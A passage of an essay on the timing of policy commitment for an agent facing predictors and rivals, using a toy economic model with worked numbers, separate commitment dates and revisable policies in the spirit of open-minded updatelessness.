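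The speed of learning also matters in a related economic model. In *A Theory of Haste with Applications to Construction of Nuclear Power Plants*, Brocas and Carrillo study a person with time-inconsistent preferences who can postpone an irreversible investment. The information gained by waiting has positive expected value if enough of it arrives between decisions, but negative expected value if only a little does.

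Nobody can yet supply values for the formula's parameters. The strategic gain g depends on who will try to predict the agent and how well they can do so, and h depends partly on when its rivals commit. To estimate v and k, the agent would have to know how much harm its mistakes will do and how soon it will discover them, including mistakes about possibilities it has not thought of. It must also make these estimates using its current beliefs, so a bad prior may mislead it about how long to keep learning. Errors also may not shrink smoothly, since one new idea can reveal that a whole policy was bad.

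Even the direction of an adjustment can be hard to guess. If opportunities disappear three times as fast, so that h is 0.3, the best time moves later, from 7.5 to 9.5, because the agent has to wait longer for the losses from its errors to fall below the smaller gains. By then the net value is only 0.02.

### Separate dates and room for revision

Some economic lessons still apply despite these differences, including that an agent need not fix all its policies at once. Suppose it also faces a second kind of decision, with the same g, h and k but a v of only 0.1. It should fix its policy for those decisions immediately and wait until 7.5 for the rest, for a total value of 1.28. If it had to fix both policies on the same date, the best date would be about 5.8 and the total value 0.89. For instance, an agent might decide early to keep explicit bargains, which it understands well, and decide later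 how to respond to threats from unfamiliar kinds of agent.

If nobody's behaviour depends on predicting the agent, g is zero and the agent should leave its future decisions open. It is then in the same position as the factory's owner.

A procedure for revising the policy can make early commitment safer, as in Woodford's timeless perspective and open-minded updatelessness. If revision reduced v from 4 to 1 in the original example and left the strategic gain g unchanged, the best time to commit would fall from 7.5 to 4 and the net value would rise from 0.38 to 0.53. But others may respond less to a policy that can change, or may provoke a revision that suits them. With these numbers, the procedure is worth having only if it reduces g by less than about 24 per cent. To keep that loss small, the agent should revise its policy when it discovers something that would have changed its original choice,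 but not merely because the policy now requires a sacrifice.
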